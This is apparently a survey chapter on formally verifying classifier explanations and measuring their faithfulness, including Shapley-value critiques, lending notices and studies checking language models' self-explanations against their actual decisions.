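Even for CNN-7, the computing time is hard to justify for everyday use. An explanation of one digit took over an hour on a GPU and contained 58% of the pixels, more than half of them unknown. The network's designers had also trained it to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of that size would probably do worse. An exact check is already practical for a small network that classifies loan applicants by 20 features.

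### Choosing a model that is easier to check

Training a network to resist adversarial examples can make it easier to explain. When Wu and colleagues did this with their small digit network, the average explanation of a correct prediction shrank from 177 to 128 pixels, while accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.9%. The share of correctly classified images on which no change within ε could alter the prediction rose from 4% to 52%.

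A more thorough solution is to restrict the structure of the model. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

With two classes, an additive model predicts the first when f(x), the sum of β₀ and all the fᵢ, is at least 0. Each fᵢ can be a complicated curve, but it depends on only one feature, so the lowest value of f in a box is β₀ plus the sum of the lowest values of the fᵢ, each over its own range. Checking an interval explanation exactly therefore means solving one small problem per feature and adding the results.

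*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find the explanation with the fewest features, which is infeasible for ordinary networks of any substantial size. The method determines how far the score could fall if each feature varied. Suppose the score is 5.8 and the possible falls for four features are 1, 2, 2.5 and 5. The first three add up to 5.5, so they can all be freed, and the explanation needs only the fourth. A deletion algorithm that started with the fourth would free it and have 0.8 left, too little to free any of the others. Both explanations are minimal, but the second has three features instead of one.

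The program only needs bounds on the falls that are tight enough to sort the features, and it can compute these bounds for all the features in parallel. A binary search over the sorted features then finds how many can be freed, so the number of checks on the full model grows with the logarithm of the number of features, to about ten checks for a thousand features.

People usually interpret an additive model by plotting the curve for each feature, but Bassan and colleagues show that these plots can mislead, so they don't replace a proof. A curve may have a narrow dip between the sampled points that is deep enough to change the prediction. In another of their examples, from credit data, one feature appears to determine the outcome, but small changes in other features reverse it.

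An additive model, however, can't represent interactions between features. The grading model isn't additive, because one more point on the project raises the score only if the project mark is at least as high as the coursework mark. Adding terms for pairs of features would allow some interactions, but the worst value of one feature could then depend on another, and the total fall would no longer be the sum of the separate falls. Whether the restriction is acceptable depends on how much it reduces accuracy on the task.

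### When the proof itself is wrong

A verifier can report that a box is valid even though the deployed network has a counterexample in it, for example because of rounding. Computers often store numbers in 32 bits, and just above 16,777,216 the numbers this format can represent are 2 apart. Suppose one layer adds 16,777,216 to an input x and the next subtracts it, so that the result in exact arithmetic is x. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 1.1 gives 16,777,217.1, which the computer rounds to 16,777,218, and the result is 2. If the network predicts B for results below 1.5, the explanation "x between 0 and 1.2, therefore B" is valid in exact arithmetic but fails on the deployed network at x = 1.1.

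Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but small errors can build up over many layers. Using the same 32-bit arithmetic in the verifier isn't enough to prevent this, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. A verifier can account for these errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, by enough to cover any order of operations. This makes the bounds slightly looser and leads to a few more unknown results.

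The encoding can also differ from the network for reasons other than rounding, such as how it handles ties. VeriX+ uses the solver to search for an input where a rival class scores strictly higher than the predicted class, so a tie doesn't count as a counterexample. In the two-unit network above, the box "x₁ in [0, 0.7] and x₂ = 0.2" would pass this test. But at x₁ = 0.1 both classes score 0.3, and the prediction depends on how the deployed software breaks ties. Gomes and colleagues require the predicted class to score strictly higher than every rival, so the same box fails their test.

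Bounds that are too tight are more dangerous than loose ones. For this same box, the paper by Gomes and colleagues gives an upper limit of 1.0 for the first score, but the instance itself scores 1.4. This is presumably an error in the text, since the paper's own rules give the correct limit. If a program made the same mistake, the solver would skip every input with a first score above 1.0 and could declare an invalid box valid because it had skipped the counterexamples.

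A false counterexample is easy to catch by running it through the deployed network. A "valid" verdict is equally easy to test only if the solver supplies a proof that a separate program can check. For a ReLU network, the proof can list the cases the solver distinguished, with a Farkas certificate for each. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole box, then checks each certificate using only multiplication and addition of fractions. Unlike the solver, the checker can be short enough for people to inspect.

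Checking proofs also takes less computation than the number of checks suggests. Finding an explanation may take hundreds of checks, but its validity depends only on the last successful one, in which all the freed features vary together, so the earlier proofs can be discarded. The remaining proof may still be very long if the solver had to distinguish many cases.

Developers can also verify the explainer by writing it in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proving that it returns only valid explanations. This is most practical when the algorithm is simple, as with the two-corner test for monotone models. Neither remedy establishes that the network in the proof is the one in use. If the deployed system rescales its inputs differently, or someone has retrained the model since, the proof is about a different function from the one deployed.

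## What validity says about faithfulness

A proof of validity shows that the model gives the same prediction throughout the box. Most people who ask for an explanation also want it to be faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model behaves on the input. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and require a faithful explanation to reflect the model's "true reasoning process". In one of their examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning that the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation.

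They argue that we can't find out whether an explanation is faithful by asking people, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model. Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't work either. Suppose a system highlights random ordinary words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached them. A test of faithfulness therefore has to compare the explanation with the model.

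### Measures of faithfulness

Most measures change the input and record how the model's output responds. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, do this by deleting words. Their explanations are rationales, sets of words offered as the reason for a prediction. If R is the rationale and s is the probability the model assigns to the class it originally predicted, the two measures are:

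comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model becomes less confident without the words in the explanation. For sufficiency, lower values are better, because they mean that those words alone preserve most of the model's confidence.

Other explanations give every feature a weight. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test whether a list of weights φ predicts how the model's score s will change:

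infidelity(φ) = E over I ~ μ of [ ( φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)) )² ]

Here I is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution μ. The weights φ give a predicted fall in the score of φ·I, and the measure is the average squared error of this prediction.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* has a different measure called sufficiency, which for a box is the same as precision. It also defines consistency:

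consistency(x) = Pr over x′ ~ μ of [ κ(x′) = κ(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ]

where e(x) is the explanation of x. In the paper's example, a model classifies a photo as savannah because it contains a zebra. Consistency looks only at photos that received this explanation. Sufficiency looks at every photo with a zebra, including one whose own explanation was a baobab tree.

Explanations that are always valid have perfect consistency, because every input explained by a box lies inside it. But explanations can have perfect consistency without being valid. If a system gave the rule "project mark of at least 7" only to students with a B, its consistency would be perfect, although many students with an A also fit the rule. The paper shows that SHAP has perfect consistency too, because its contributions and a constant add up to the model's output.

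These measures can disagree sharply with each other and with validity. Suppose a student in the grading example has 10 in quiz, exam and homework and 9 in the project, so the score S is 10 and the grade is an A. Since a higher S favours an A, we can use S as the model's score, and we can remove a mark by setting it to 0.

| Marks given as the reason | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Valid when fixed? |
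|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Exam | 1 | 4 | No |
| Quiz and exam | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Project and exam | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| All four | 10 | 0 | Yes |

Comprehensiveness ranks the exam above the project as an explanation, even though a project mark of 9 guarantees an A and an exam mark of 10 doesn't. The project scores badly because the coursework is also enough for an A, so removing the project mark doesn't change the grade.

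Infidelity depends heavily on the changes we choose. If we remove one mark at a time, the score falls by 1 when we remove the quiz, the exam or the homework, and doesn't change when we remove the project. Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 predict this exactly, so their infidelity is 0, even though the project, which gets no weight, is the only mark that guarantees the A by itself. If we remove all four marks together, the same weights predict a fall of 3 but the score falls by 10, so the infidelity is 49.

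The last row of the table shows a weakness that these measures share with validity. An explanation that gives the entire input as the reason gets the best possible values, just as a box containing only the instance is always valid. DeYoung and colleagues address this by comparing rationales of fixed lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. Coverage serves the same purpose for interval explanations.

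They also found that a more faithful explanation can be less plausible. On film reviews, they ranked words in several ways, including by LIME and by attention, the internal weights with which a network combines words. Removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words. But the attention ranking agreed more closely with the words people had marked, scoring 0.417 to LIME's 0.280 on a scale from 0 to 1.

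### Three choices behind every measure

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity, comprehensiveness and the sufficiency of a rationale can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The paper constructs a model with four yes/no features and three lists of weights, each the best on a different measure.

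They don't conclude that two of the measures must be wrong. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, but a list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. In their view, each measure settles a question that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, and the right measure depends on what the explanation is for.

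They describe a measure by three choices: which inputs to compare with the instance, how to assess the model's response to each comparison, and how to aggregate the assessments. As a formula,

Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω ~ ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

where e is the explanation, ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ is the assessment and A is the aggregation. The paper puts eight measures for weights and rationales into this form. It doesn't cover boxes, so the last two rows of the table below extend the framework beyond what Shanklin and colleagues propose.

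| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted change, with a minus sign | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Fall in the score | None needed |
| Sufficiency of a rationale | The rationale alone | Fall in the score, with a minus sign | None needed |
| Precision | Random inputs from the box | 1 if the class is unchanged, otherwise 0 | Average |
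| Validity | Every input in the box | 1 if the class is unchanged, otherwise 0 | Minimum |

Precision and validity score each input the same way, but precision takes the average score and validity takes the lowest. For the invalid rule with the quiz limit rounded up to 7, the average is about 0.99999 and the lowest is 0.

A valid box has the highest possible precision, so precision never ranks an invalid box above a valid one, whereas comprehensiveness can. Validity is coarser than precision because every invalid box scores 0, while precision distinguishes a box with rare exceptions from one with many.

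The minimum doesn't quite fit the framework, because Shanklin and colleagues require the aggregation to depend only on the distribution of the assessments. As shown earlier, a project mark of exactly 9 makes the box "Q in [0, 6.6] and R in [7, 9]" invalid, but under uniform marks the box still has a precision of 1, like the valid box that stops at 8.8. The assessments therefore have the same distribution in both boxes, so any measure that depends only on this distribution, such as the average or a low percentile, must give both boxes the same value.

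Choosing another distribution doesn't solve the problem in general, because no distribution can give positive probability to every point of a continuous box. It does work when the set of possible inputs is finite, or when we know where a counterexample would have to be. For a monotone model, we can give the box's lower and upper corners a probability of one half each, and the minimum over those two points determines whether the explanation is valid.

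Such exceptions can matter in practice. Teachers often award whole marks, so a project mark of exactly 9 has probability zero under the uniform distribution but is common in a real class.

Measures that depend on a distribution can also change with the population. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* splits a census dataset into two groups with different shares of high earners and compares the consistency of four methods. Anchors was the most consistent in one group (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885). A proof of validity doesn't need to be repeated for each group if it covers every input that can occur in either.

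### Is a valid explanation faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg list several assumptions that researchers rely on when they test faithfulness. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. A valid rule can't fail this test, because the model makes the stated prediction everywhere in the box and the rule doesn't apply anywhere else.

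A valid box simplifies the model by leaving out all inputs beyond its limits, so it can be incomplete without being wrong. This also answers part of Jacovi and Goldberg's case for measuring faithfulness by degrees. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" because any explanation simplifies the model and must therefore deviate from it on some inputs. Their argument holds for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. But they also suggest that an explanation might be trustworthy in one region of the input space even if the method that produced it isn't reliable everywhere.

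Equal predictions don't imply equal reasoning in ordinary computer programs. Suppose one lending program calculates a score from income and debt. Another runs one of two identical copies of the same formula, depending on the applicant's sex. The two programs agree on every applicant, so they have the same valid explanations, and none of the minimal ones includes sex. An investigator therefore can't tell from these explanations whether the software uses the applicant's sex. This could matter later if somebody updates only one of the copies.

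Whether a valid explanation is faithful therefore depends on how we define faithfulness. Validity isn't enough if an explanation has to describe the steps of the computation. If it has to describe the model's behaviour, as Shanklin and colleagues require, a valid explanation is faithful in one respect, because its ranges guarantee the prediction. Behaviour is what matters to a customer who wants to know whether sex affected the decision, and in the example sex had no effect.

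Software may return different valid explanations for two models that behave identically. An incomplete verifier computes bounds from a network's weights, and two networks can represent the same function with different weights. The verifier may therefore prove a feature unnecessary in one network but return "unknown" for the other. The resulting difference between the explanations comes from the verifier rather than from the models' predictions.

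Valid explanations can violate another assumption on Jacovi and Goldberg's list, that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. For the student with four tens, a deletion algorithm keeps the quiz and the exam if it tries the project first and then the other marks in order. If the quiz mark is 9.9 instead, the algorithm must also keep the homework, because the quiz and exam now contribute only 8.97. The two students are almost identical and both get an A, but one explanation has two conditions and the other has three.

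This instability is inconvenient for readers, but it doesn't make either explanation false. Yeh and colleagues measure the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by a small distance, and they point out that a method that gives every input the same explanation scores best. Stability is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

A more serious objection is that a box containing only the instance is valid but uninformative. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* includes a similar case, a method that highlights every word of a film review. Its sufficiency and consistency are both 1 by definition, but the estimates from samples were 0 because no two reviews had the same explanation, so there was nothing to compare. A verifier doesn't need a second review with the same explanation, so it would correctly report that the explanation is valid.

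### Which changes would alter the prediction

A valid box also doesn't determine the predictions outside it. The student with marks of (5, 10, 5, 8) gets a B with the reason "quiz between 0 and 6.6, project between 7 and 8.8". With the other marks unchanged, the student would have needed a quiz mark of 8⅓ for an A, though they may conclude from the reason that 7 would have been enough. The range ends below 8⅓ because the rule must also hold for students with perfect homework.

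Contrastive explanations, which came up earlier in connection with deletion, answer the student's question. They are the minimal sets Y of features for which

∃x ∈ F: [ x_j = v_j for each feature j not in Y ] and κ(x) ≠ c.

This student has two, {quiz} and {project}, because raising either mark far enough gives an A.

Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. Suppose a bank's model looks at salary if the applicant has a job and at savings otherwise, and approves the loan if the amount it looks at is high. An applicant with a job, a high salary and high savings is approved, and the explanations are:

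- **Abductive:** {job, salary} and {salary, savings}
- **Contrastive:** {salary} and {job, savings}

A low salary alone would lead to a refusal. If the applicant lost the job, the decision would depend on the savings, which are high, so a refusal would also require losing the savings.

A hitting set of several sets contains at least one element of each, and it is minimal if removing any element would leave one of the sets without a member in it. The minimal hitting sets of the two contrastive explanations contain the salary and either the job or the savings, and these are the two abductive explanations. The minimal hitting sets of the two abductive explanations are the salary alone and the job with the savings, and these are the contrastive explanations.

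This duality holds for every classifier. The deletion example showed why a sufficient set must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Conversely, if we change only features outside an abductive explanation, everything in that explanation stays fixed, so the prediction can't change.

Izza and colleagues also add ranges to contrastive explanations. For the student with a B, a quiz mark of 8⅓ or more would give an A if nothing else changed, and so would a project mark of 9 or more. Neither range can overlap with the valid range for the same mark, because a mark in both would have to produce both a B and an A.

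This argument works only if every value in the contrastive range changes the prediction. The paper's formula requires just one such value. "Quiz between 6 and 10" satisfies it, because a quiz mark of 10 gives an A, but this range overlaps the valid range from 0 to 6.6. The paper's theorem that the ranges don't overlap therefore needs a stricter definition than the formula provides.

### The dispute over Shapley values

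SHAP calculates each feature's contribution as a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. For a model with m features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over sets T without i of [ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where v(T) is the model's average output when the features in T keep the instance's values and the others vary. This is the same as revealing the features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the average, and averaging over every possible order.

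Some researchers in formal explainability object that Shapley values can give weight to features that are irrelevant to the prediction, in the sense that they appear in no abductive explanation. A relevant feature can also get a value of zero. Both happen in the bank's model. Here are the exact Shapley values for two approved applicants, assuming that all eight combinations of the three features are equally likely:

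| Applicant | Job | Salary | Savings | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, high salary, high savings | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 | {job, salary}, {salary, savings} |
| Job, high salary, low savings | 1/4 | 3/8 | −1/8 | {job, salary} |

A job and a high salary guarantee approval whatever the savings are, but the savings of the applicant with low savings still get a value of −1/8. For the other applicant, the job belongs to an abductive explanation but gets a value of zero, because two opposite effects cancel in the average. If we already know the salary is high, learning about the job raises the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1. If we know only that the savings are high, it lowers the chance from 3/4 to 1/2, because the model then uses the salary instead of the savings.

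These Shapley values can be defended as correct measures of something different. If we know only that an applicant's savings are low, the chance of approval falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the negative value reflects this drop. Yeh and colleagues also prove that Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity for one particular way of removing random sets of features, meaning that no other list of weights better predicts the resulting changes in the score.

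The objection is therefore strongest against a common way of reading these values. Somebody who sees a zero will probably conclude, wrongly, that the job made no difference, and somebody who sees −1/8 may wrongly think that the other applicant nearly lost the loan because of low savings. But the features with positive values do form a valid explanation for both applicants, so the values are still of some use as a guide to what guarantees the prediction.

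We can also keep the Shapley formula and change v. If v(T) is 1 when fixing the features in T guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, the values for the applicant with high savings become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. For the applicant with low savings, they are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. An irrelevant feature now always gets zero, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Every relevant feature gets a positive value. However, this method takes a lot of computation, because each v(T) needs a validity check and the number of sets doubles with every feature.

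The choice of values affects lending in the United States, where a lender must tell a refused applicant the "principal reasons" for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, from researchers at Wells Fargo, that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and reports the factors with the largest Shapley values. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors have Shapley values of 2 each, while late payments have 3 and inquiries 2.5, so a notice with two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries.

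Suppose the lender refuses any score above 6 and an applicant with none of these problems scores 0. This applicant scores 9.5. The two named factors add up to only 5.5, so they don't guarantee a refusal, and "late payments and inquiries, therefore refused" is invalid. Correcting either of them alone would leave the score above 6. Correcting the credit use alone would lower the score to 5.5 and get the loan approved, but the notice doesn't mention credit use, so the applicant would have no reason to check whether it was recorded correctly.

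Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by what each correction would achieve alone. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one achieves nothing, so the ranking would leave out both. Contrastive explanations avoid this problem because they can name a pair. In the example they are {credit history}, {credit use} and {late payments, inquiries}, so the applicant has three ways to get a different decision.

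### How people read an interval

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They warn that people can't reliably judge an explanation by looking at it. If an explanation suggests that an image classifier relies on the wrong part of a picture, a viewer can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

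A proof removes part of this uncertainty. If a valid explanation contains a condition that looks wrong, and the prediction is no longer guaranteed without it, the fault is in the model's behavior rather than the explanation, and whoever is responsible for the model has something to fix. The college admission rule that mentions a rich hometown is an example.

Proofs could also make people too trusting. According to earlier research that Dembinsky and colleagues cite, people accept predictions more readily when they come with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. A label such as "formally verified" might strengthen this effect, even though the proof doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

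Readers can also misunderstand the range itself. The rule "Quiz between 0 and 6.6, project between 7 and 8.8, therefore B" guarantees a B for every student who fits it, but some readers may take it as a description of typical B students, and others may think the grade changes at 6.6. In the small test of Anchors described earlier, students who had seen one rule left more than half of the income cases unanswered, so most of them probably didn't assume that the prediction changes where a rule stops applying. But the test didn't include cases just beyond the end of a numerical range, such as a quiz mark of 7 in the example above, where the right answer is that the grade can't be known from the rule.

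## Checking explanations written by language models

An interval has explicit limits, even if some readers misunderstand them, but a written reason often doesn't. If we ask a language model why the student with marks of (5, 10, 5, 8) got a B, it might answer, "Your project was strong but your quiz was only average, so you got a B." Most teachers would accept this, and it is hard to contradict because a reader can stretch "strong" and "average" to fit the next case. A language model can also write an equally fluent explanation of a classifier it has no information about, so fluency is no evidence that the reason is valid.

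### From a sentence to a box

Someone has to translate this sentence into a region of inputs and a claimed prediction, here a B, before it can be checked. The region depends on which marks count as "strong" and "average". The exam and the homework don't appear in the sentence, so they may take any value.

| "Strong" project | "Average" quiz | Result | Exceptions under uniform marks |
|---|---|---|---|
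| Exactly 8 | Exactly 5 | Valid | None |
| 7 to 8.8 | 4 to 6 | Valid | None |
| 7 to 8.8 | 4 to 7 | Invalid | 1 in 32,400 |
| 7 to 10 | 4 to 6 | Invalid | 1 in 3 |

The last translation is probably the most natural, since a perfect project is also a strong one, but it has by far the most exceptions.

An explanation that gives no bounds can still be refuted. We fix the features it names at the instance's own values. If these values don't guarantee the prediction, no wider ranges around them will. "You got a B because your project was strong" is false however we define "strong", because a student with 8 in the project and 10 in everything else gets an A. If an explanation passes this check, we know only that those exact values are sufficient. A student with 6 in the quiz and 7.5 in the project still can't tell what grade to expect. A solver could widen the values into ranges, but the limits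 would then come from the solver, not the explanation.

The translation can also be wrong. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains language models to write constraints for solvers, acknowledges that a solver can't decide whether the constraints express what somebody meant. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) points out that if the translation is poor, the solver may only make an answer look more rigorous.

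Repeating the translation helps expose ambiguity. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does this for 64 safety requirements of a dialysis machine, which a language model translates into constraints for the solver Z3. If several translations of the sentence about the B gave different boxes, we would know to ask for numbers before running the check.

We can also start from a proof. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) describes a system that generates text from a formal certificate and requires every state in the text to appear in the certificate. For a valid box, the text could be "anyone with a quiz mark up to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8 gets a B", and a program could compare its numbers with those in the box.

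### Explaining another model

When a language model explains a different model, the solver needs access only to the model being explained. An exact check of the translated sentence is therefore practical if that model is a small tree ensemble, however large the language model is. Recent studies have run other tests instead.

Gross and Spieker (2026, *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*) study language models that explain policies. A policy chooses an action, such as which direction to move on a slippery grid, in every state of an environment. They described seven environments formally and used a program called a probabilistic model checker to compute the exact probability of reaching the goal from each state. They then asked the language models questions with definite answers, such as which action is best or which of two states is safer.

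Qwen3.5 scored 85% on average, Gemma 4 31B scored 70% and Gemma 3 1B scored 43%, below the 51% for random answers. The questions were chosen to be difficult, and on randomly selected ones the smallest model scored about the same as random answers. Results also varied by environment. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, but only 59% on a scheduling task where random answers scored 53%.

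The averages are rough. In four environments, every score on the two questions that compare states for promise or safety is exactly 0 or 1, even for random answers. These scores probably rest on very few cases, but they count as much in the averages as scores based on 20 states.

The reference answers are exact, but they describe the environment under the best possible play, not any particular policy. Gross and Spieker argue that a language model that gets these facts wrong can't explain any policy faithfully. This seems too strong, because a badly trained policy may avoid a safe tile, and a correct account of that behaviour depends on what the policy does there. They note that the same model checker could analyse a fixed policy. A program could also check a rule such as "in the top two rows, the policy always moves right" by testing all eight states it covers on a 4 × 4 grid.

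In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) use one language model to turn the output of SHAP, LIME or a similar method into prose, and a second to judge the result. The judge accepts the text or sends it back with comments. When the researchers checked the texts by hand, they found errors in 22% to 41% of them, depending on which model had written them. The best judge correctly assessed 95.2% of the 940 texts from the best writing model, making about 45 mistakes. Accepting every text would have been right 78% of the time.

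However, the judge compares the text only with the SHAP or LIME output, so its approval doesn't prove anything about the classifier. In the earlier loan example, SHAP assigned a value of zero to one approved applicant's job, although the job and salary together guaranteed approval. A perfect judge would still accept the sentence "Your job contributed nothing" because it reports that value accurately.

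A solver could replace the judge, though neither study tried this. It would reject the broadest translation of "strong project, average quiz" by returning a counterexample, a student with 9 in the project. The language model could then add an upper limit for the project.

### Counterfactuals that don't change the prediction

Language models can also explain their own predictions, for example by giving a counterfactual, an edited input that would receive a different prediction. A counterfactual is easy to check because it makes a claim about only one input. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) recommends running the model again on the edited input in a new chat session. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports that predictions change significantly when the original prediction and the request for a counterfactual are instead left in the conversation.

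Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The models' explanations largely agreed with human judgement, but their counterfactuals didn't always change the prediction. They propose generating varied candidates and testing each one. If 30% of candidates work, for example, at least one of seven independent attempts will work about 92% of the time. They call a counterfactual valid if it changes the prediction, which is a much weaker property than the validity of a box.

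A counterfactual can pass this test and still be useless, such as telling our student to "score 10 in everything" to get an A. "Score 7 in the quiz" is a smaller change, but it leaves the grade at B. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds the same trade-off in language models, which tend to offer trivial edits that do change the prediction. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models produced edits that changed their predictions more reliably. One style of prompt made the edits smaller and closer to human reasoning, but they changed the prediction less often, so the explanations became more plausible but less accurate.

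### A rule that fits neither the data nor the predictions

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) ran the closest test to an interval check in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, because they turned written rules into regions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 labelled points in two dimensions, asked it to classify new points and state the rule it had used, and then drew the boundary implied by that rule.

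| Predictions match the data | Stated rule matches the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The rule failed to match the data in 14 of 20 tasks, but it may have misrepresented the model in as few as four. In those four, the predictions largely followed the data, so the rule must also conflict with the predictions. In the other ten, the rule and the predictions may have been wrong in the same way, in which case the rule accurately explains a bad classifier. Counting the points where the rule and the predictions agree would show whether this happened.

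*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) gives another example of this distinction, using problems that have the same correct answer whether a model receives them as an image, as text or as both. A model's claim that the missing version would have changed its answer is wrong about the problem but may be right about the model's abilities.

### Are the named factors necessary or sufficient?

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's explanations with its decisions in two tasks. In the first, the model matches a client, described by 18 fields, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rates the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. In both tasks, it also names the three factors that most influenced its answer.

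To measure necessity, the researchers change one factor and record how often the decision changes. To measure sufficiency, they keep one factor, hide the others and record how often the decision stays the same. They try each altered input three times. The table shows averages over eight models, four of which are GPT-5.4 at different reasoning settings.

| Measure | Choosing an advisor | Rating risk |
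|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the stated ranking with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of the stated ranking with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor beats a named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beats a named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The explanations contain some information about the decisions but often leave out a stronger factor. More reasoning made these omissions less common. When choosing advisors, GPT-5.4 left out a factor with higher sufficiency in 76% of cases without reasoning and in 40% at the highest reasoning setting.

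The sufficiency score doesn't show whether the three factors together guarantee the decision, because it tests each one alone. For example, the quiz and the project together guarantee the student's B, though neither does alone. The necessity score depends on the size of the change to the input. The risk rating changed about 71% of the time when the researchers replaced the top-ranked risky passage with one from a contrasting category, and 31% of the time when they replaced it with another passage of the same kind.

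Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, also test explanations against the model, by inserting a word into a question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They measure whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words, because counting only the words that change the answer would give a perfect score to a model that repeats the whole question. Among the 62 models they tested, larger ones did better, but differences between training methods were often due to the length of the explanations.

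Some researchers are more optimistic. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour, and helped more than explanations from a different model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) finds that such explanations help people too, although how much depends on how the test questions are constructed. These results are good evidence that the explanations are informative, but an informative explanation can still have exceptions.

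### Which texts count

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold as the probabilistic abductive explanations described earlier, but with inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. For text, the distribution determines which words surround the quoted phrase. Suppose the same classifier rates 2% of reviews containing "great" as negative on one website and 30% on another. The explanation "contains 'great', therefore positive" has 98% precision on the first site and 70% on the second.

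Sometimes no fragment of a text can guarantee the prediction. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) give the example of the one-word review "great", which is positive but is also part of the negative review "not great", so even quoting the whole review isn't sufficient. This can't happen with a fixed list of features, because fixing every feature's value leaves only the original input. They prove that every input has a sufficient explanation exactly when no input is part of another input with a different prediction. Nine of their ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and reviews violate this condition, so no classifier that reproduces the labels in those nine can have a sufficient explanation for every input.

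An explanation can avoid the problem by specifying the whole text, as in "the review is exactly 'great'", but it then applies to only one review.

### What an exact guarantee would require

The definition of validity assumes that a model always gives the same prediction for the same input. Language models may not do this. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also says that even removing a comma can change the output. A proof of validity would have to fix the model version, the prompt and the method of choosing each word, or guarantee a minimum probability for the answer.

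The tests of self-explanations described here are all behavioural, so they can't rule out a counterexample. Nobody appears to have proved exact validity for an explanation of a language model with 70 billion parameters, which is about 4,000 times as large as the biggest image network in the verification studies discussed earlier.

Trying every input is possible only when the prompt is a form with few options. Suppose an explanation fixes three of the 18 fields in a client's profile. If each of the other 15 fields had two possible values, checking the explanation would take 32,768 queries to a deterministic model, which is feasible. With five values each, it would take about 30 billion.
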